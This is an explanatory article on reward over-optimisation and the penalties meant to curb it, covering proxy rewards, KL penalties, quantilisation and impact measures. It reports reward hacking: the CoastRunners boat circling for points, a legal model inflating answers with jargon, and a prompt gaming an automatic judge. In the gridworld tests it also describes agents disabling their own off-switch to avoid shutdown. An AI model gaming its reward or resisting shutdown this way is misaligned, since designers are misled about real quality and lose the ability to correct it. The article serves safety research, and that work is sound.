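# Over-optimisation in reinforcement learning and the penalties meant to limit it

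## Proxy rewards and what happens when they are pushed too far

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. The agent's designers choose the score, which is nearly always a proxy for something they cannot measure directly. Over-optimisation is training on that proxy past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving and starts to get worse. It occurs in both video games and large language models. Many remedies subtract a penalty for extreme behaviour from the score.

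### Agents, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning as a step-by-step exchange between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state $S_t$ (the information it has about its situation) and takes an action $A_t$. It then receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, a single number, along with the next state. In a boat-racing video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the actions the steering commands, and the reward the points scored since the last step.

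The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Formally, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and in practice a neural network usually computes it. A good policy has a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, an agent that collects a reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. So a small reward on an endless loop can give a higher return than a large one that ends the game.

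Training lets the agent act, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. Designers convey their intentions to the agent almost entirely through the reward. Sutton and Barto therefore warn against rewarding an agent for steps towards the goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for captures might find ways to take pieces even while losing the game.

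Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the model's response. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the unit tests pass, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer.

### The proxy and the true objective

The true objective $J(\pi)$ is how well a policy $\pi$ does what its designers want, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average proxy reward it earns. Training raises $\hat J$. Usually nobody can write $J$ down in full, and measuring it even roughly requires expert reviewers or independent tests.

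OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of the gap, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

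The game counted points correctly, and the learning algorithm found a way to score a lot of them. The error was in assuming that scoring points would go along with racing. That assumption presumably holds for people because they try to race when they play a racing game.

A proxy reward can be wrong without being harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks behaviours correctly, so an agent that maximises it also maximises the true reward. A proxy causes harm only when it ranks behaviours in the wrong order and the agent can reach the behaviours it misranks.

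In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the problem in language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to compression. Designers want many things at once, such as truth, tone and safety, but combine them into one number. Outputs of very different quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can then get the same score, and training tends to favour whatever earns that score most easily. They argue that the same weakness affects rewards from human judgements, AI judges and automatic checkers. A checker that looks only at the final answer, for example, gives full marks to a lucky guess.

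### Rising, then falling

In the typical case the proxy is a fair guide at first. Policies that score better really are better, and both curves climb. Wang and colleagues explain the turn as follows: strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those in the evaluator's training data, and out there superficial features dominate the score. The proxy goes on climbing while the true objective levels off and declines. Wahi's test for over-optimisation compares two successive points in training:

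$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t).$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, as the regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. (Experiments on language models had already traced the whole curve, rise and fall, by 2023.)

Over-optimisation still occurs in recent models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model through reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. On 320 held-out examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also grown 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, which made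 them look more like a lawyer's work.

Those early checkpoints show a fall with no rise before it, and any theory of over-optimisation has to account for this. According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues studied a related method, which picks the highest-scoring of several sampled outputs, and found that the true reward can follow four courses: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always produce a rise and then a fall, though that pattern is common enough to plan for.

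### Four failures that go by similar names

Wang and colleagues note that the literature uses several related terms as synonyms or near-synonyms. The problems these terms describe have different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish between them.

Over-optimisation differs from the more familiar problem of *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, even though both are scored by the same measure. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgements, explains that an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is flawed. Holding back some data for testing, the usual safeguard against overfitting, therefore doesn't reveal over-optimisation if the same proxy scores the test. Overfitting can also produce a bad proxy, when a reward model overfits the human comparisons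 it was trained on.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. The term refers to a behaviour, whereas over-optimisation refers to a stretch of training. Hacking may be present from the start of training, or may raise the proxy without changing real quality. Wahi reports an example of the latter from a production system, where a change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an automatic judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision at finding defects did not change. OpenAI's boat-racing agent was certainly hacking its reward, but it was also a case of over-optimisation only if it raced better earlier in training, and OpenAI's account describes only its final strategy. Theorists have since given hacking stricter, formal definitions.

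In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish changing the reward function itself from corrupting the information that function receives about the world, and they exclude gaming a reward that works as built. They note that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. An agent that used the bug to set its own score would be tampering. The CoastRunners agent does not fit the definition, because it left the points counter alone and scored within the rules of the game.

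*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else, as the designers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excludes plain incompetence. A penalty for pushing the reward too hard can do little here, because the proxy and the true objective agreed in training. However, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved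 the result.

### Subtracting a penalty

To limit over-optimisation, designers commonly change what the agent maximises. In place of the proxy alone, training maximises

$$\hat J(\pi) - w\,P(\pi),$$

where the penalty $P$ measures how extreme the policy's behaviour is and the weight $w$ sets how much that counts. Lambert gives the same general form for language models. At $w = 0$ the penalty disappears. At a very large $w$ the agent does whatever keeps $P$ at its minimum, however much reward it gives up.

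A simple example shows how much depends on $w$. Let $x$ be how hard the agent pushes, starting from zero. The proxy reward is $10x$, which always rises with $x$, so with no penalty the agent pushes without limit. The true value is $10x - x^2$, because pushing does some good but also does harm that grows with the square of the effort. True value peaks at 25 when $x = 5$, falls to zero at $x = 10$, and is negative beyond that.

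If the penalty is $x^2$, the agent maximises $10x - w x^2$. The slope of that expression is $10 - 2wx$, which is zero at $x = 5/w$, so the agent settles there.

| Weight $w$ | Agent settles at $x$ | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 200 | −200 |

A weight of 1 gives the best possible result, 25. Doubling the weight reduces the result by 6.25, while halving it reduces the result to zero, so in this example a designer who is unsure of the right weight should err towards a stronger penalty.

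A weight of 1 is right because the harm in the true value happens to be exactly $1 \times x^2$. If the harm were $2x^2$, the same proxy with the same weight would still settle at $x = 5$, where the true value would be zero. A designer who could see only the proxy column would have no reason to pick 1 and might be tempted to pick 0.25. Choosing the weight took knowledge of the true objective, which the proxy was meant to replace.

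Choosing the form of the penalty also took knowledge. With a penalty of $wx$ instead of $wx^2$, the agent maximises $(10 - w)x$. It pushes without limit if the weight is below 10 and doesn't push at all if the weight is above 10, so no weight holds it at 5. Stopping training early also requires someone to know when $x$ has reached 5.

In practice, designers can gain some of this knowledge by training at several penalty weights, having people or independent tests judge the results, and keeping the best. This method is only as good as the judging, and Wahi cautions against treating any such evaluation as infallible.

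### What to penalise

When the true objective is unavailable, a penalty has to measure something else that tends to accompany harm. Most later penalties are based on either the policy's distance from a trusted policy or the agent's effect on its surroundings.

A distance penalty charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy, an earlier policy whose behaviour people already accept. For a language model this is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For a single state it is

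$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

Suppose a reference policy has learned to steer by imitating human players. At the mouth of the lagoon it has two actions: it stays on the course with probability 0.9 and turns in with probability 0.1. If training moves the new policy to an even split, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.$$

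A policy that always turns in has a divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.30. The divergence would be 6.91 if the reference policy turned in only once in a thousand times, and infinite if it never did. So the penalty is heaviest on actions that the reference policy almost never takes. It is zero only when the two policies are identical.

The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the even-split case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51, which is one reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people who train models often call it one. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the new policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to them. As of 2026, KL divergence is the most popular penalty for training on human preferences, although Lambert's *Lecture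 10* lists several of that year's recipes for tool-using agents that drop it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward for changing its environment, measured against a baseline such as the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, argues that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. It also suggests that side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are, in which case an agent could learn a penalty on many tasks and apply it to new ones. The paper also proposes penalising influence, to keep the agent out of positions where it could easily do damage, even if it has done none so far.

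The two families of penalty would have affected the boat differently. A distance penalty would have discouraged the turn into the lagoon itself, provided that the human players whose play the reference policy is based on seldom went there. An impact penalty would have discouraged ramming other boats, but would have done little to discourage circling in an empty lagoon, even though circling gets the boat no nearer the finish.

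## Proposals up to 2017 for agents that do not maximise

### Goodhart's law and satisficing

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law, and usually shorten it to a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

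Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, restated Goodhart's law for AI in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016). A measure that tracks the objective over its ordinary range often stops doing so at extreme values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a designer who notices that cleaning an office well normally uses more bleach, and so rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach. The robot can earn this reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how badly such a measure fails depends on how often it is wrong by a very large amount.

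If optimising too hard causes the problem, one remedy is to optimise less. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and psychology, argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level. He called this *satisficing*, and meant it as a description of how people decide, not as a safety measure.

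A satisficing agent is not automatically safe, because an extreme plan can also be good enough. The CoastRunners agent's loop in the lagoon outscored human players, so an agent that needs only the average human score could settle on the same loop. Someone looking for a flat sees mostly ordinary flats, so the first acceptable one is probably ordinary too. A program may search in a quite different order, and the first acceptable plan it finds may not be ordinary. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also describes as obvious the objection that a satisficer might build a maximising agent, since that is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

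Capping the reward has a similar weakness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a cap removes the incentive to pursue strategies with a small chance of an enormous payoff, but a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still reach the cap by closing its eyes.

### Quantilisation

Taylor's proposal, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, keeps the idea of "good enough" but specifies where the options come from. The designer starts with a base distribution $b$ over actions, which might, for example, reflect how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $b$. Taylor calls such an agent a $q$-quantiliser. With $q = 0.1$ it picks from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution. With $q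 = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that have non-zero probability under $b$.

Since the kept actions held a total probability of $q$ and must now add up to 1, the agent divides each one's probability by $q$. Write $\pi_q(a)$ for the new probability of action $a$. Above the cut-off it equals $b(a)/q$, and below the cut-off it is zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than $b(a)/q$. So for every action,

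$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{b(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The proof does not depend on the value of $c$, so the bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of.

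Suppose that a disastrous action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution, and that $q = 0.01$. If the action's proxy score is in the top 1 per cent, its probability rises to 1 in 100. If its score is lower, the agent never takes it. A maximiser always takes it if it has the highest proxy score.

Quantilisation also achieves the highest expected proxy reward of any strategy with this guarantee. A strategy that takes some action $a$ with probability greater than $b(a)/q$ breaks the bound if all the harm lies in that action. A quantiliser maximises expected proxy reward within this limit by giving actions their maximum allowed probability, starting with those with the highest proxy reward, until the probabilities sum to 1.

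Ryan Carey of Oxford University contrasts this with subtracting a penalty in *When to use quantilization* (2019). An agent that maximises the proxy minus a charge for unusual actions still tends to settle on one action, and that action may conceal any amount of harm. (A KL penalty on the whole policy does leave the agent choosing at random, but it sets no fixed ceiling on how much likelier an action can become.)

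The designer must still choose $q$. If the base distribution's average hidden harm is $k$, the true value of quantilising is at least the average proxy reward minus $k/q$. With $k = 0.2$, the deduction is 2 at $q = 0.1$ and 20 at $q = 0.01$, so moving from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent improves the guarantee only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 18. Carey notes that for many rewards, simply imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee.

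### Objections and replies

The base distribution must be safe, because the bound only limits a quantiliser's expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's. Human behaviour is a plausible base, but a uniform distribution over everything a machine could do is a poor one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that formal results about maximisers' tendency to seek power also hold for quantilisers with a uniform base.

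Even human behaviour may not be safe in the required sense. Suppose an ordinary action, through long chains of consequences, does 1,000 units of good half the time and 1,000 units of harm the other half. The average effect is zero, but the bound depends only on the harm, which averages 500. At $q = 0.01$ the bound on expected harm is 50,000, which gives no protection when no action can do more than 1,000 units of harm. MIRI concedes that quantilisers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

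Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared the guarantees of different strategies under different assumptions about the effects that the proxy omits. Quantilising has the best guarantee if those effects can be disastrous but only modestly good. If they can be wonderful but only modestly bad, either maximising or imitating does better than quantilising. If they can be good or bad without limit, only imitating guarantees anything, and Carey thinks this is the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous task.

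The bound also weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. If an agent writes a program one character at a time and quantilises each choice with $q = 0.5$, no character becomes more than twice as likely as before, but a particular sequence of 100 characters can become $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as likely. The bound on each character is therefore of little use if the harm depends on the whole program.

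The natural solution is to quantilise once, over whole plans. That restores the bound, but the number of possible plans is enormous. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this problem for Markov decision processes, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size, so quantilising a policy is not fundamentally harder than optimising one. The method assumes that total harm is a weighted sum of harms at individual states. For the program-writing agent, that would mean treating all the text written so far as part of the state.

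The bound on a quantiliser's harm also limits its usefulness. If people would hit on a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser based on their behaviour finds it at most once in 10,000. It never chooses plans that people would never try. The limit matters less for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Taylor also suggested limiting the agent's impact only within a specified domain, so that it could act more freely elsewhere.

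Carey's experiments gave quantilisation mixed support. The quantilisers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of human games, taken from 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right the car was, while the true aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward but was supposed to travel. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, but the designers did not want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers.

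In all three games, the maximising agents gamed the proxy and the quantilisers beat them on the true objective. Compared with plain imitation, quantilisers with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better in Hopper but somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but the comparison with imitation does not fully support that claim.

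### Aiming for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) add an upper limit to Simon's threshold. They designed an agent whose expected totals must fall inside a target set, called an aspiration, which can cover several quantities at once. In their example, a shopper should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. More fruit is not better, and the agent never combines the quantities into a single score.

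The agent uses a model of its environment and updates its target at each step. Suppose its target is an average of 10 points. It calculates that going left allows expected totals from 0 to 8, depending on what it does later, and going right allows 12 to 20. It can choose left or right with equal probability, aiming for 8 if it goes left and 12 if it goes right, which averages 10. At the next step, it reduces its target by any points it has received and repeats the process. Each new target is achievable from the agent's new position.

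Calculating exactly what is achievable becomes difficult with many quantities, so Dima and colleagues approximate it by mixing a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the environment. Many policies meet the same target, so the designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them, which a maximiser leaves little room to do.

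The guarantee holds only if the model is correct and the environment is finite, with no recurring states. It also covers only averages, so the agent in the example could instead score 0 or 20 with equal probability. A target range around human scores would have ruled out the CoastRunners agent's full score, but the agent could have circled the lagoon for most of the race and then stopped. To prevent that, the designers would have to think in advance of adding a second quantity, such as distance along the course.

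### Low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, took a different approach. They tried to limit how much an agent changes the world whatever its goal, so that even a badly chosen goal would do little damage. Their agent maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is its task, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that the agent cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on the task.

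The baseline is a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make that a real possibility, the proposal is to send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The agent compares its predictions given $X$ with its predictions given $\neg X$.

The two worlds will differ in the position of nearly every atom, so the comparison has to be coarse. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing many of them. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination of values:

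$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent estimates the probabilities itself. If the formula is taken literally, the largest difference in probability can be tiny even if the AI has changed almost everything, because with billions of variables every single combination is extremely unlikely in both worlds. Adding up the differences would avoid this. The KL divergence fails because the AI is certainly on in one world and certainly off in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

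An agent with no impact is useless, so the designers must allow the effect they want. They could start with a huge penalty weight $\mu$ and lower it until the agent does something. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe, because the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous as $\mu$ falls.

One proposal is to exempt the wanted effect from the penalty. In one version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random device picks one if the AI is off. The designers make an announcement if the chosen stock beats all the others, and the agent compares only worlds in which that announcement occurs. It would occur one time in 1,000 without the AI, so a world with a winning pick is not a strange one, and the AI can make it more likely without penalty. As with quantilisation, the AI raises the probability of a good result that could have happened anyway.

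In another version, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give the right number and still expect to have little impact. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on. In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Kosoy also objected that if the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe equation-solving program would be enough. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, its "correct" coordinate might work through some mechanism nobody intended.

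Choosing the variables is difficult. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument about an AI that has very slightly unbalanced the Earth and so will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The list therefore has to reflect what people care about, which the approach was meant to avoid specifying. Armstrong and Levinstein themselves warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and that an agent able to modify itself might alter the probability estimates behind $R$. *Low impact*, an explanatory article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes Armstrong's early suggestions as "mostly shot down", but still better than having none.

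*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out more modest work that researchers could begin at once. One task was to find a workable definition of change to the environment, and the paper described how simple definitions fail. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state will resist changes that other people make. Comparing its behaviour with doing nothing is better, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The result can also depend on how the designers describe the world, since a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as not changing at all.

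Penalties on influence also had problems. One standard measure of influence, empowerment, measures how precisely an agent can control its future. A button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of influence by this measure. An agent might also break a vase to reduce the penalty, because it would then no longer have the option of breaking it later.

The paper proposed a first experiment in a toy world where an agent has a simple job, such as moving a block, among obstacles such as vases. The layout would change every episode, and nobody would tell the agent not to break the vases. If a penalty worked there, researchers could try it in real environments, and eventually in applications entirely different from the ones where they developed it.

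## Impact penalties, from 2018

The low-impact proposals up to 2017 were mostly thought experiments. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and the University of California, Berkeley turned the idea into penalties that a learning agent could compute, and tested them in small simulated worlds. The penalties often reduced damage there, but some versions gave agents an incentive to cause harm that they would not otherwise have caused.

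Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split every impact penalty into two choices. One is the baseline, the state of the world with which the penalty compares the actual state. The other is the deviation measure, a formula for how far apart the two states are. On each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - w\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

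where $r$ is the proxy reward, $s_{t+1}$ the actual next state, $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline, $d$ the deviation and $w$ the penalty's weight.

Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so a strict ban on such changes would rule out those tasks. The penalty's weight should be high enough that an agent crossing a room walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps, but low enough that the reward for the omelette still exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

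### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline gives the agent a reason to block changes it did not cause, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. In their example, a conveyor belt in a restaurant is carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, although its task is only to walk to another square.

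The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein's world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on is a version of it. The customer would still eat the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

This baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. The agent can avoid the resulting penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. *Offsetting* is when an agent undoes its own useful effects like this.

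*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems, and Krakovna's group adopted a variant when they revised their paper. The baseline, called stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, on the step when it moves it. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent would gain nothing by putting it back.

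A comparison after a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from now on, makes the same prediction from the baseline, and compares the two. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment and discount the more distant ones.

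### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let $\rho(x, y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$\rho(x, y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x, y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount rate. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, shrinks as $y$ gets further away, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to $y$ at all.

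The *unreachability* measure is $1 - \rho(s_t, s'_t)$. It hits its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging how much harder each of the $m$ possible states has become to reach. Writing $[u]_+$ for $u$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the measure is

$$d_{\mathrm{RR}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{y} \big[\rho(s'_t, y) - \rho(s_t, y)\big]_+ .$$

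*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, considers goals instead of states. The designers supply $n$ auxiliary goals, which are reward functions other than the agent's task. Let $V_i(s)$ be the highest discounted return on goal $i$ that the agent could get from state $s$ if it pursued nothing else. The penalty is the average change:

$$d_{\mathrm{AU}}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t) \big|.$$

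In the 2019 version, Turner and colleagues divided the total change by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, instead of by $n$. A penalty of 1 then corresponds to losing all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

AUP penalises gains in what an agent can attain as well as losses. Suppose that people will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Compared with doing nothing, preventing the shutdown only increases what the agent can attain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

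### Breaking a vase in a six-cell room

In a simple example, a room has two rows of three cells. The agent starts at the top left, a vase stands in the top middle, and the goal is at the top right. Walking into the vase breaks it permanently. The direct route takes two steps, and the detour along the bottom row takes four. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the impact penalty uses a stepwise inaction baseline.

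A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The agent can be in any of five cells while the vase is intact, and in any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. At the start all 11 are within reach. After breaking the vase, the agent can reach only six. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is therefore

$$\frac{5}{11} \approx 0.45$$

for stepping into the vase, and zero for every other step on either route. The detour costs two extra steps, so the agent takes it if $0.45w > 2$, which means a weight above 4.4.

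For AUP, suppose there are two auxiliary goals and a discount rate of 0.9. One pays 1 on every step while the vase is intact, and the other pays 1 on every step the agent spends at the bottom left. By standing still, the agent keeps an attainable return of 10 on the vase goal and 9 on the corner goal, because it is one step from the corner. If it steps into the vase, those returns fall to 0 and 8.1, and the penalty is

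$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|10 - 0| + |9 - 8.1|\big) = 5.45.$$

Stepping down into the corner leaves the vase goal at 10 and raises the corner goal from 9 to 10, for a penalty of 0.5. So AUP slightly penalises even an ordinary step. The penalties total about 5.86 on the direct route and 1.86 on the detour. The difference is 4, so the agent takes the detour if the weight is above 0.5.

In this example the designers thought of the vase and wrote a goal about it. Random goals also work, and the same room suggests why. If each of the 11 states has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent patient enough to ignore travel time will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Breaking the vase puts five states out of reach. The chance that the best state is one of them is 5/11, so the loss reduces the reward the agent can get under nearly half of all random goals. With five random goals, the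 chance that none is affected is $(6/11)^5$, about 5 per cent.

### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues built the sushi and vase problems as gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time. They took a third gridworld, called Box, from a 2017 test suite that researchers have since rewritten as text for language models. In Box, the agent must push a box out of its way, and if it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and cannot get it out again. Each world has a hidden performance score that reflects what the designers want, including safety.

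The experiments combined each baseline with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting and tested penalising any change instead of only losses.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails Box | Fails Box; offsets if discounted | Fails Box |
| Relative reachability | Interferes | Offsets, unless undiscounted and charging only for losses | Passes all three |
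| Attainable utility | Interferes | Usually offsets | Passes all three |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where interference and offsetting brought the score down to 0. In those two worlds a penalty had little to fix, and a badly designed one caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. The agent needed a penalty only in Box, where it scored 0 without one. Unreachability did not help there, because pushing the box in either direction is irreversible and so incurs the same penalty.

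The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world, and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who cannot measure the true objective cannot choose a weight this way. The tests are therefore better evidence against the combinations that failed, because they failed at all eight weights, than for the ones that passed.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In each, the agent could do one kind of damage: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Their main AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary goals and used a perfect model of its world to look nine steps ahead. They also changed its design one feature at a time.

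| Agent | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | None |
| AUP, starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Vase |
| AUP, charging only for losses | Off-switch |
| AUP without a model of the world | Off-switch |

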